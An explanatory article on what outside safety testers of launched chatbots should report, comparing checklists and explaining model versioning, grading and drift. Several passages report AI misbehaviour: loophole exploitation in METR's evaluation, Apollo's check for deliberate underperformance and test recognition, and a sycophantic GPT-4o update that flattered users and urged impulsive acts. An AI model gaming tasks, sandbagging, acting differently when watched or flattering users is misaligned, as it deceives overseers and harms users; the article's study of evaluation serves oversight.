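# Minimum reporting standards for outside safety tests of launched AI models

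## Outside tests of newly launched AI models

An outside test is a safety test that someone other than the developer runs on a publicly released AI model and then publishes. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Testers typically want to know whether the model will help with something dangerous or illegal, or harm a vulnerable user. They send the model requests, record its answers and count the unsafe ones.

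Campaign groups and newsrooms, sometimes together, run outside tests of launched AI models, as do public auditors, university researchers and security firms. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots, as Engadget reported in *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on prompts it put to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Canada's industry department (ISED) accepts in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) that testers in such different positions will disclose different amounts, but still proposes a minimum for all of them.

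### Testing before launch and after

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) sort tests by how closely the tester is tied to the developer. The developer's own staff run first-party tests, contractors run second-party tests, and people with no contract run third-party tests, with grey areas in between. Outside tests are third-party tests of a model already on the market. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for handling reports of AI flaws, says third parties are far more numerous, bring expertise and perspectives that the developer's staff lack, have no conflict of interest, and can react fast when a problem appears. The claim about conflicts is overstated, because a campaign group has a cause and a security firm may have a product to sell. This is presumably why ISED asks testers to disclose their own interests as well as any tie to the developer.

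For tests before launch, the developer invites an evaluator and decides how much access and background information to provide and how long the work may take. Two evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). A non-disclosure agreement may limit what the evaluator can publish. In exchange, the evaluator can see things that no customer sees, such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests. OpenAI has given Apollo and another evaluator, METR, records of its models' intermediate reasoning since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

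An outside tester has access only to the product. Charnock and colleagues count this as a weakness because the product's protections hide what the underlying model could do, and because usage limits can keep the sample too small for firm statistics. They are right about tests for dangerous capabilities, which are their subject. But many outside tests check whether the protections work for ordinary customers, and only the objection about usage limits applies to those.

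### The basic terms

A model is the trained program that turns a prompt (the user's message) into an answer. Customers know it by a product name, which can stay the same while the model behind it changes. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, but developers do not use the word consistently. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) treats "chat-latest" as a snapshot, although OpenAI updated the model behind that name four times between late June and late November 2026.

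A system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, the application's builder or the tester, usually precedes the user's message. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitors and account rules a developer uses to try to stop harmful answers. GAO's testers encountered several, including refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts. Some writers use the word more narrowly. The glossary in OpenAI's playbook covers only protections around a model or product, which seems to exclude refusals the model learned in training.

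A trial is one run of one prompt, which produces one answer or one conversation. Models generate text partly by chance, so a model can refuse a prompt in one trial and help with the same prompt in another. A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The harmful-response rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of trials, and readers need to know the rule for what counts as harmful to interpret it.

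### An invented test

Suppose a consumer charity wants to know whether a newly launched chatbot will help people cheat the elderly. Its staff write 100 prompts, each asking for help with a fraud. A volunteer downloads the free app, opens an account and pastes each prompt once into a fresh conversation. The charity then gives the 100 answers to an AI model and tells it to count an answer as harmful if a fraudster could use it. The AI grader marks 30 as harmful. On Tuesday the charity emails the developer's press office the figure and two of the answers, asking for comment by noon on Wednesday. The developer replies that it takes safety seriously and could not reproduce the problem. Thursday's headline is "the model gave harmful help in 30% of tests".

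Someone who reads only the headline knows none of this, and each missing fact changes what the 30% means.

A test report should identify the model version, because the developer may replace the model after the test, leaving readers with one that the testers never tried. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in its model release notes (2026) an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that kept the same name. Users of the same app may also get different models. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, it offered the model on eligible paid plans but not to free users, so a test on a free account would have missed it.

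Test results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Besides the app, there is usually an API, a programming interface that other companies use to build the model into their own products. The app comes with the developer's system prompt and perhaps extra filters, whereas an API customer can write the system prompt. If the volunteer had used the API, the 30% would describe what a software engineer gets from the model. The rate for someone using the app to try to steal a relative's savings might be 5% or 50%.

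Now suppose the charity had run each prompt ten times and counted a prompt as failed if any of the ten answers was harmful. Thirty failed prompts would produce the same headline figure, but the number of harmful answers could be anywhere from 30 in 1,000 (one for each failed prompt) to 300, a rate of 3% to 30%. The two ways of counting also give very different results in published work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) looked at 160 prompts that earlier researchers had put to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model. The earlier researchers used one answer per prompt and counted 31% as successes for the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and got 83% when they counted a prompt as a success if any of its 50 answers succeeded. The two teams' graders were not identical, but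 that is unlikely to account for much of the difference.

The results also depend on who judged harm. An answer that explains how a common telephone scam works could help a fraudster, but it could also help a family spot the scam. Suppose about 14 of 100 answers are harmful, and the AI grader catches nine in ten of those but also flags one in five of the harmless ones. It would flag about 30 answers, of which 13 would be harmful and 17 harmless. The prompts need the same scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "harmful" prompts about political activity in that set of 160 and found that helping with them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly allowed in two.

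The developer's statement that it "could not reproduce" the result is weak evidence against the charity's figure. The developer had only two answers, no full list of prompts and one day to reply, so it could not have checked the figure, and a failure to reply would not have confirmed it either. If the charity had sent every prompt and answer with the times of the conversations, a reply such as "we ran the same prompts on the same version and found 8%" would have been evidence.

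*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a harm rate as a probability that depends on the model, how the testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the kind of misuse they have in mind and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate for the same model. For example, Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covers a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (the article gets the group's name wrong). The article later gives a figure of 82% for trials in which the testers tried to get round the safeguards. It does not give the number of answers behind either percentage.

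### Three kinds of claim

The charity could have made a weaker or stronger claim. The weakest is that the failure happened at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof". GAO's finding is an example, since it reports that each of the four chatbots produced a feasible attack plan but gives no rate. This type of claim needs the least documentation because one genuine answer is enough to prove it. The reader needs to be satisfied only that the named product gave that answer on the stated date and that the answer is harmful.

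A claim that the failure happens at a certain rate needs more detail, because the prompts, the number of trials, the settings and the grader all affect the figure. A reader who lacks any of these cannot tell what the figure is a percentage of. The figure also needs a margin of error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval (the range one would expect from repeating the exercise with similar questions) of 74% to 89%. By the same arithmetic, the charity's 30 in 100 means a rate between about 22% and 40%, before allowing for the grader's mistakes.

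As with any other rate, how much a failure rate of zero shows depends on the size of the test. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public set, and two models, one twice as safe as the other. If the worse model gives a harmful answer once in 100 trials and the better one once in 200, a clean result is nearly fourteen times as likely to come from the better model. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. With 520 prompts, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result once the worse model's rate drops below roughly one in 750. For the rarest and worst harms, an existence claim with little documentation can therefore outweigh a large test that found no failures.

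The strongest claim, that one model is worse than another, needs the most documentation, because the report has to cover both tests and show that only the model differed between them. Using the same grader for both is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail exactly half the time, and a grader that is right about 80% of the answers from either. If the grader's mistakes lean towards false alarms on one system and missed harms on the other, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A league table would then rank one system well above the other, even though they are equally safe.

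OpenAI's playbook instead divides claims by purpose: what a model is capable of, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how models compare. The resulting advice, that a report should state which claim its set-up was built to test, also applies here. The charity's headline is a rate claim, while the evidence the charity showed the developer could support an existence claim.

### What "minimum" means

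The idea of a minimum reporting standard comes from older sciences. In medicine, the EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* describes such a guideline as a minimum list of the information that lets, for example, a reader understand a paper and a researcher replicate the work. Biologists wrote a similar list in 2001 for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009) describes the list's purpose as letting others interpret the results unambiguously. For an outside test of an AI model, the minimum is the least information that lets a reader interpret the result and a competent researcher who wasn't involved try to repeat the test.

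Someone who tries to repeat a test from its report may well fail through nobody's fault. The developer may have withdrawn the model. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says that answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for reasons on the provider's side such as how it batches requests. Sometimes only certain people can repeat a test, because ISED wants testers to keep methods of defeating safeguards out of public reports and to pass them securely to the developer or to a government institute. A public report can still describe these methods in general terms and name who holds them.

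A report can meet the minimum standard and still describe a poor test, but its disclosures let readers see that the test is poor. Experts have not yet agreed on what the minimum should be. Several checklists exist, but the International Network leaves open which steps a tester with little money should prioritize, and its guide does not cover tests of safeguards, the kind that the charity ran. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

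Reporting a small test need not take much work. The charity could have met most of the requirements with a note under its headline. In it, the charity would have said that it tested the free app on 12 October from a new adult account, and given the model name as the app displayed it. It would have said that it tried each of 100 prompts once, in a fresh conversation, and that an AI grader applied the rule printed below. Two members of staff agreed with the grader on 44 of the 50 answers they checked, and the note would have included that figure along with the margin of error, 22% to 40%. Finally, the charity would have said that it sent all prompts and answers to the developer a week before publication.

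## Proposed reporting checklists and what they require

The main proposals for how to report AI tests date from 2025 and 2026. Governments, academics, professional evaluators and one developer wrote them, mostly for tests unlike the charity's. Some are meant for developers that publish their own results, and others for evaluators who work under an agreement with a developer. An outside tester can use much of these lists, but none fits an outside test without changes.

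### What the government institutes ask for

The most general list comes from ISED, the department that houses Canada's AI Safety Institute. It asks every evaluator to report at least:

- the question the test addresses, and the uses of the model to which the results apply
- what the evaluator measured, and how
- the model or system, and its settings
- limits on how to read the results, including statistical uncertainty
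- any potential conflicts of interest

For the method, ISED calls for the formula or code behind each score, plus the prompt and version of any AI grader or the instructions for human graders. Evaluators should also report to what extent people checked the automatic grades. For the system, it calls for the version, the system and user prompts, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording of an answer is.

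ISED's item about uses matters a lot for outside tests, though it is easy to skip. It is meant to tell readers whether the tester was imitating a typical customer, a specialist or someone with bad intentions, and whether the result describes one attempt or hundreds of rewordings. The charity could have covered this briefly by stating that it made one attempt per request, imitating a typical customer.

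The post contains two different lists of five items. The summary at the top leaves out conflicts of interest and includes advice on withholding sensitive details instead. A tester who read only the summary would not learn that ISED counts conflicts of interest as part of the minimum.

ISED's advice on withholding information covers methods of defeating safeguards, dangerous material in the test questions, and questions that developers might later train their models on. For dangerous questions, ISED suggests publishing how the evaluator wrote and checked them, perhaps with made-up examples. To keep developers from training on the questions, the evaluator should withhold some, though how many is still debated. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more information than the public, and the developer may need all of it. Disclosure should also increase with the system's potential impact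 and risk. This advice leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment. ISED repeatedly asks for "enough" information but gives no example of a report that has too little.

The International Network's guide is much more specific and covers far fewer tests. The Network began with a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, announced by NIST in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It finished the guide in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that the guide is intended for third-party evaluators and organizations that assess models for governments and businesses.

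Much of the guide is based on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on automated benchmark tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and software marks the answers. The Network took three design principles from it: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the evaluator should weigh thoroughness against cost. For detail on most steps, the guide refers readers to the draft. The draft also covers analysing and reporting results, whereas the Network's guide does not cover interpreting them.

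The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and all settings. They should also keep complete logs of the model's answers and any AI grader's decisions. The guide calls for several trials per question, a stated method of combining the results, a measure of uncertainty, and a check of any AI grader against human judgments on a representative sample.

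It also addresses a problem that the other lists barely cover. Testers often reword their prompts until the model responds in a useful way, and a success rate measured on those same prompts will be too high. The Network therefore wants testers to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the published figure from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final result. This leaves a small tester with few questions for the final result. If the charity had kept only 30 of its 100 prompts for the final count and found nine harmful answers, its margin of error would have widened from 22–40% to about 17–48%. The charity didn't need to split its prompts because it never adjusted them, and a report should state when no adjustment was made.

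The guide excludes safeguard tests, including tests of whether a model refuses. The charity's test would fall outside the guide for two further reasons. The Network covers only existing sets of questions, and the charity wrote its own. The Network also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a harmful-response rate measures.

Most of the record-keeping applies unchanged to other tests, since a tester can log the version, count the trials and check the grader whatever the test is about. The advice on drawing out a model's best performance transfers badly, because a test of what ordinary customers get should leave the settings as those customers find them.

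The guide and the Canadian post seem to conflict on one point. The Network tells evaluators who try to get round safeguards to document their methods and the effects, while ISED tells them to keep such methods out of public reports. Testers can do both by keeping the methods in a private log, but the guide doesn't state this explicitly, and a newcomer could easily take "document" to mean "publish".

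### A list from a company under test

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026, after several years of outside evaluators testing its models by invitation. Reports should, in its view, give six details:

- the claim the test supports
- the content of the tasks
- the system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards
- the budget, meaning the number of attempts, the computing cost and the time
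- the methods used to draw out the result
- the checks for anything that could have distorted it

The list applies to AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI strongly emphasizes the "harness", its word for the prompts, tools and control program around the model, because changing the harness can change the score. A consumer chatbot has something similar, but the developer built it and the tester can't see most of it.

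The playbook's checks for distortion are its most useful part. OpenAI cites an evaluation by METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but lowered this to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes instead of doing the work. The playbook also covers models that recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but its recorded reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it had recognized a test in 52% of the samples, compared with zero in the comparison condition.

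Some of these checks apply differently in an outside test. For example, OpenAI treats a refusal as a possible source of error, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, while the charity was looking for refusals.

OpenAI says that anyone claiming safeguards hold should try the strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of adversary, within a stated budget. A test with a weaker attack supports only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple prompting. It is therefore fair to object that an attack was too weak when a test finds that safeguards hold, but the objection has little force when they fail. For example, if a chatbot helps with fraud when someone just asks, the tester doesn't need a stronger attack.

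OpenAI also wants safeguard tests to report which protections were in place. An invited evaluator can ask the developer, but an outside tester can often report only that they tested the app with whatever protections it had that day. A sensible checklist would accept that answer.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. The playbook asks those who test the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. Competitors may not consider that harness neutral. The six details don't include conflicts of interest, and all six are subject to "security or confidentiality concerns", but the playbook doesn't say who decides. The advice doesn't always favor OpenAI, though, since stronger methods of drawing out a model's abilities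 will usually make the model look more dangerous.

Neither of the two most detailed lists, the Network's and OpenAI's, covers tests of a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, which are the most common kind of outside test.

### Lists for developers and professional evaluators

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard written for developers, who usually publish a report that includes their own safety tests when they launch a model. It sets out how these reports should describe tests of chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, according to the summary by the research institute GovAI.

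The criteria cover the threat that a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed on the same tasks, and what the developer concluded. The comparison with people is worth copying because a chatbot is less of a problem if it gives a fraudster only what any search engine would, and few readers can judge this from the answers alone.

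STREAM does not need an item on what the developer received, because the developer is also the tester. For the same reason, it needs little on how to identify which version was running. Outside testers, by contrast, know their own motives and methods well but can see little of the system.

*Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper, focuses less on technical method than on the circumstances of an audit, which can make even a rigorous test hard to interpret. An audit card has six headings: who the auditors are (including conflicts of interest), the scope of the evaluation, the method, the resources and access the auditors had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Of all the lists, this one would probably tell readers the most about a campaign group or a security firm, though it was designed for the work of audit firms and institutes.

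AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) also covers the circumstances in which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. Transluce calls it a standard and checklist on its *Governance* page.

AEF-1 includes conditions on access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped write the standard and has adopted it, says it meets the access condition by testing snapshots as close as possible to the version that customers will get. Outside testers of launched models already test the customer version. Under the independence condition, the developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

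In the AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask evaluators who work inside AI companies to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The signatories also rule out any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds.

AEF-1's checklist includes a conflict-of-interest question on whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though an evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

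Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so a careful reader of the assessment could have found out about the talks. But an evaluator who disclosed only what the form required would have left the talks out. Scientific journals commonly ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not bar a rival developer from doing so, although evaluators would have to disclose a rival's shareholding. Another complaint is that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the medical journal editors' policy is one page. This is less fair, because AEF-1 also covers access and other conditions of the work.

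Most outside testers would easily pass AEF-1's test of control because they have no contract with the developer. Their conflicts of interest have other sources, such as a product that a security firm sells or a cause that a campaign group promotes. A newspaper may be suing the developer over copyright or selling it articles. A reporting form for outside tests would have to cover these conflicts, preferably with a look-back period like PNAS's.

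### The Evals Consensus study

Most of these lists record what one organization or a small group of authors thought best. The Evals Consensus project surveyed a larger group using a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals separately, see the group's overall response, and then rate them again. This is meant to let experts change their minds without deferring to the most outspoken person in a meeting.

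In this study, 121 participants in four groups, which included AI laboratories, auditors and regulators, rated 32 candidate practices over two rounds and reached consensus on 27. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the resulting guidance launched after a public consultation, with a statement signed by individuals and organizations from around the world. In *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, David Manheim, the project's head of methodology, discussed unclear reporting as a common failure of AI tests.

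Participants agreed on 27 of 32 practices, but consensus in a Delphi study means that the ratings passed a threshold, and an overall threshold can hide a split between groups. If the threshold were 75%, 91 of 121 participants would be enough to pass a practice, even if the other 30 all belonged to one group and rejected it. If that group were the laboratories, they would be unlikely to adopt the practice despite the consensus. Ratings broken down by group are therefore a better guide to whether developers will cooperate.

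According to the AI Evaluation Digest, the guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations as well as how to report them. The 27 practices are a lot for a volunteer testing a model on a phone to follow. A study of this kind can show that experts approve of a practice, but not which five to keep when there is time for only five. The International Network has also left that question open.

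### What the lists leave out

The table compares five of the proposals on six facts that a reader of an outside test would want to know. "Access surface" is the route by which the tester reached the model, such as the app or the API. "Grader validation" means measuring how often the grader agrees with qualified human judges. Audit cards use broad headings, so their row gives the heading each fact would fall under. AEF-1 is left out because it mainly sets conditions for the relationship between an evaluator and a developer.

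| Proposal | Version and date | Access surface and system prompt | Sampling | Grader validation | Disclosure to the developer | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISED | Version only | System prompt only | Settings and margin of error | Extent of human checks | Advice on what to share, but no item in the report | Yes |
| OpenAI | Model only | Harness, including prompts and interface | Reasoning setting and number of attempts | No, though it asks for checks on scoring | No | No |
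| International Network | Version only | Provider and prompt templates | Settings, number of trials and how to combine them | Yes | No | No |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Version, and how it relates to the launched model | Safeguards in force | Number of runs and uncertainty | Yes | Does not arise | No |
| Audit cards | Scope | Resources and access | Method | Method | Process integrity | Yes, under auditor identity |

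The most surprising omission is the test date. ISED, OpenAI and the International Network all ask which model the evaluator tested, but none of them lists the date of the test among the things to report. That may be reasonable for an evaluator who has a fixed snapshot, but it is a serious gap for someone using an app, where the date may be the only clue to which version answered.

The checklists only partly cover the access surface. The Network comes closest, because it recognizes that different companies may serve the same model in ways that affect its answers. But its guide is written for evaluators who connect by software, and it has no line for "free app, adult account, no payment", which would be the most important line for the charity.

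No checklist clearly requires evaluators to report what they sent the developer before publication and how long it had to respond. ISED describes what an evaluator might send to a developer but doesn't require the evaluator to report what was sent. Without this information, readers can't weigh a developer's denial. Invited evaluators need this item less because the developer is involved from the start, which is probably why no checklist includes it.

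The lists agree on a good deal, especially on the need to identify the model and describe the method. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. The Network based its guide on the NIST draft, and ISED, which belongs to the Network through its institute, describes its own proposals as consistent with both. SecureBio staff helped write both STREAM and AEF-1. Reuel co-wrote *Audit Cards* and also *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which calls its newer scheme an interpretive layer for evaluation reports. A fairly small group of specialists has been writing the lists, and few of them run the kind of test that newspapers report.

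None of the proposals was written for journalists. ISED lists developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers as evaluators, and a reporter would have to count as an independent researcher. ISED's five elements would suit a newsroom reasonably well, since they need no special software and would fit in a short box beside the article. The Network's guide would be useful to a newsroom only as a reference for whoever analyses the results.

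A checklist for journalists could also build on their usual practice of asking a company for comment before they publish. They already decide what to send and how long to wait, so they would only have to report both. Headlines would be harder to address, because they can turn "30 of 100 answers on one day" into "the model gives harmful help". The lists cover limits and caveats at length, but they don't deal with articles that put the caveats at the bottom of the page, where most readers never get to them.

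### Fixed forms or flexible ones

According to UK AISI, members of the International Network consider reporting templates effective but have not agreed on how flexible they should be.

One argument for a fixed reporting form is that current reports are inconsistent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of the leading developers, found that templates, content and style vary with the audit, the auditor and the developer. According to some analyses it cites, report quality has declined over time. Readers comparing two reports have to look for the same fact in different places, and may not notice when it is missing. A form would make omissions easier to see, because a report that left out the system prompt, for example, would have an empty box.

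ISED accepts that more uniform reports would be easier to compare and expects the use of templates to grow, citing one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it warns that a rigid approach could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. The AEF-1 question about staff shows that a form can miss important information even when nobody is gaming it. The question covered only current employment, so the accurate answer was no, which left out the closely related fact that mattered.

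Reporting forms also become outdated. OpenAI says evaluators used to treat models like chatbots, judging one answer to one prompt. A template from that period would have had no field for the harness or for the number of times an agent could retry a task. If every evaluator had been required to use it, their reports would have been consistent but would have left out details that can decide the result.

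These objections are strong for method, where tests differ and practice is changing fast, but much weaker for plain facts such as the date of the test, how the tester accessed the model and the number of trials. Every outside test has these facts, and it is hard to see how requiring testers to report them in a standard order would hold back innovation. A checklist should probably have a short fixed part for such facts, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, followed by free text on how the tester chose the prompts and judged the answers. Conflicts of interest need both a few set questions, so that nobody can skip the subject, and an open question asking what else a sceptical reader would want to know.

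## Identifying the system tested: version, date, access and system prompt

A headline about an outside test usually names a product, such as ChatGPT or Grok, but the developer can replace the model behind that name or change the instructions, filters and tools around it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a security warning lists the affected versions and those versions never change, so readers can check whether they have one. Someone who reads in June that a chatbot failed a test in March usually can't tell whether they are using the system that failed. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a finding "unbound", meaning that it may have been true of the system at the time, but nobody can now identify that system.

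Regulators also have difficulty identifying which version of a model they are dealing with. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

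### Names that move

Developers offer many models through their APIs under both dated and undated names. A dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, refers to a snapshot, while an undated one, such as gpt-4.1, refers to whichever version the developer currently serves. Testers who have the choice should use the dated name and print it in full.

Testers can't always choose a dated snapshot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked for the API name closest to each of seven models in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. They found a dated snapshot for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the closest match for GPT-5.3 Instant was gpt-5.3-chat-latest, a name whose underlying model can change. At the time of another comparison, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), ChatGPT gave GPT-5.3 Instant to anyone who hadn't logged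 in, so the model these users got was one of the hardest to match to a specific version.

One product name can cover several models at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, an automatic router chose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer each message. Routing can depend on a message's content, so a question about fraud might go to a different model from a question about cooking. Users on the same plan may also get different models, because OpenAI tries out promising updates on a small number of ChatGPT users before a general release. A volunteer whose account is in such a trial would test a model that most customers don't have.

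Wang and colleagues looked for such effects by spreading their trials over several accounts on the same plan. They found no significant difference between accounts, which is mildly reassuring, though they could not rule out hidden routing. Testers can't see the router's decisions, but they can report which mode they picked from the app's menu and whether the app showed which model answered.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

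OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the clearest case of a model changing under one name, an update to GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

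The app labeled the model GPT-4o throughout, so "we tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT in late April" could describe the old model, the updated one, or the updated one with a corrective system prompt. During the release and the rollback, two people could have received different versions at the same moment. These differences could decide the result of a test of how a chatbot treats a user in a mental health crisis. For a test on Sunday evening, the reader would need the hour and time zone as well as the date.

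OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. It promised to announce even subtle updates. These announcements help readers of a test report only if the report gives the date of the test.

The sycophantic version lasted a few days, and outside testers can no longer access it. Most versions last longer, but developers withdraw old models, and access can stop for other reasons. In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a note from Claude's system prompt about one such case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anyone who wanted to check a test from the first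 three days had to wait nearly three weeks.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need lasting access to models that newer ones have replaced, so that others can repeat their tests. Where the developer offers no such access, saved transcripts are the best remaining evidence of what a withdrawn model did. Open-weight models are an exception because the developer has published their files. A tester can keep the files and publish a hash, a short code calculated from their contents. Anyone who later gets the same code from their own copy knows they have the same model.

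### How often served models change

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in businesses, points out that developers announce when they will retire a model but often say nothing about smaller changes in its behaviour. Engineers call these changes drift. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several possible causes, including further training, compression and a new system prompt.

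*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes the broadest attempt to measure drift. Researchers checked 189 API endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model) hourly for more than four months. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some APIs report the probability the model assigned to each possible token. The researchers requested a single token each time and looked for shifts in these probabilities too large to be noise.

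The researchers detected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Companies that host these models can change how they run them, which can make the models less stable than users might expect, given that the published files stay the same. When the researchers asked about suspected changes, two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

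At least 152 of the 189 endpoints showed no detectable change, since the 37 changes found can have affected at most 37 endpoints. That is more stability than the alarm about drift might suggest. But the method works only where an API reports probabilities, and it can't show whether a change made the model more or less safe.

Ristea and Mavroudis found much more variation, though in a weaker signal. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that OpenAI says identifies the set-up that handled the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one prompt from one US account, with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 codes for six model names. The steadiest name, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, while the undated gpt-4.1 returned 223. No code appeared in more than 19% of any name's responses.

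A dated model name doesn't fix every part of the system that handles a request. OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint with some responses, and this code can change while the model name stays the same. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the answers changed, because OpenAI has not documented exactly what it covers, and it may mean only that a different machine handled the request. Testers should save the fingerprint if they get one, but many won't get one because OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

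*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, gives safety testers more reason to worry. The researchers tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour completely reversed. Both API names in the study end in "latest", so a dated snapshot might have been steadier.

A test that runs for several weeks may cover more than one system without the tester noticing. An easy precaution is to repeat some of the first prompts at the end, several times each, and report whether the answers look different. Tests that compare two systems should run on both at the same time. For this reason, Wang and colleagues sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds.

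### One prompt, three routes

The charity's volunteer might ask a model for a letter that would persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings. The volunteer can send the same prompt through the developer's app, the developer's API or another company's servers.

In the app, the model receives the developer's system prompt along with the request, any standing preferences the user has entered, and perhaps "memories" the app has stored from earlier conversations. A teenager's account may have stricter protections than an adult's, and the app's rules may differ by country. The model may search the web before it answers. Filters may check both the request and the answer, and the user may not know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

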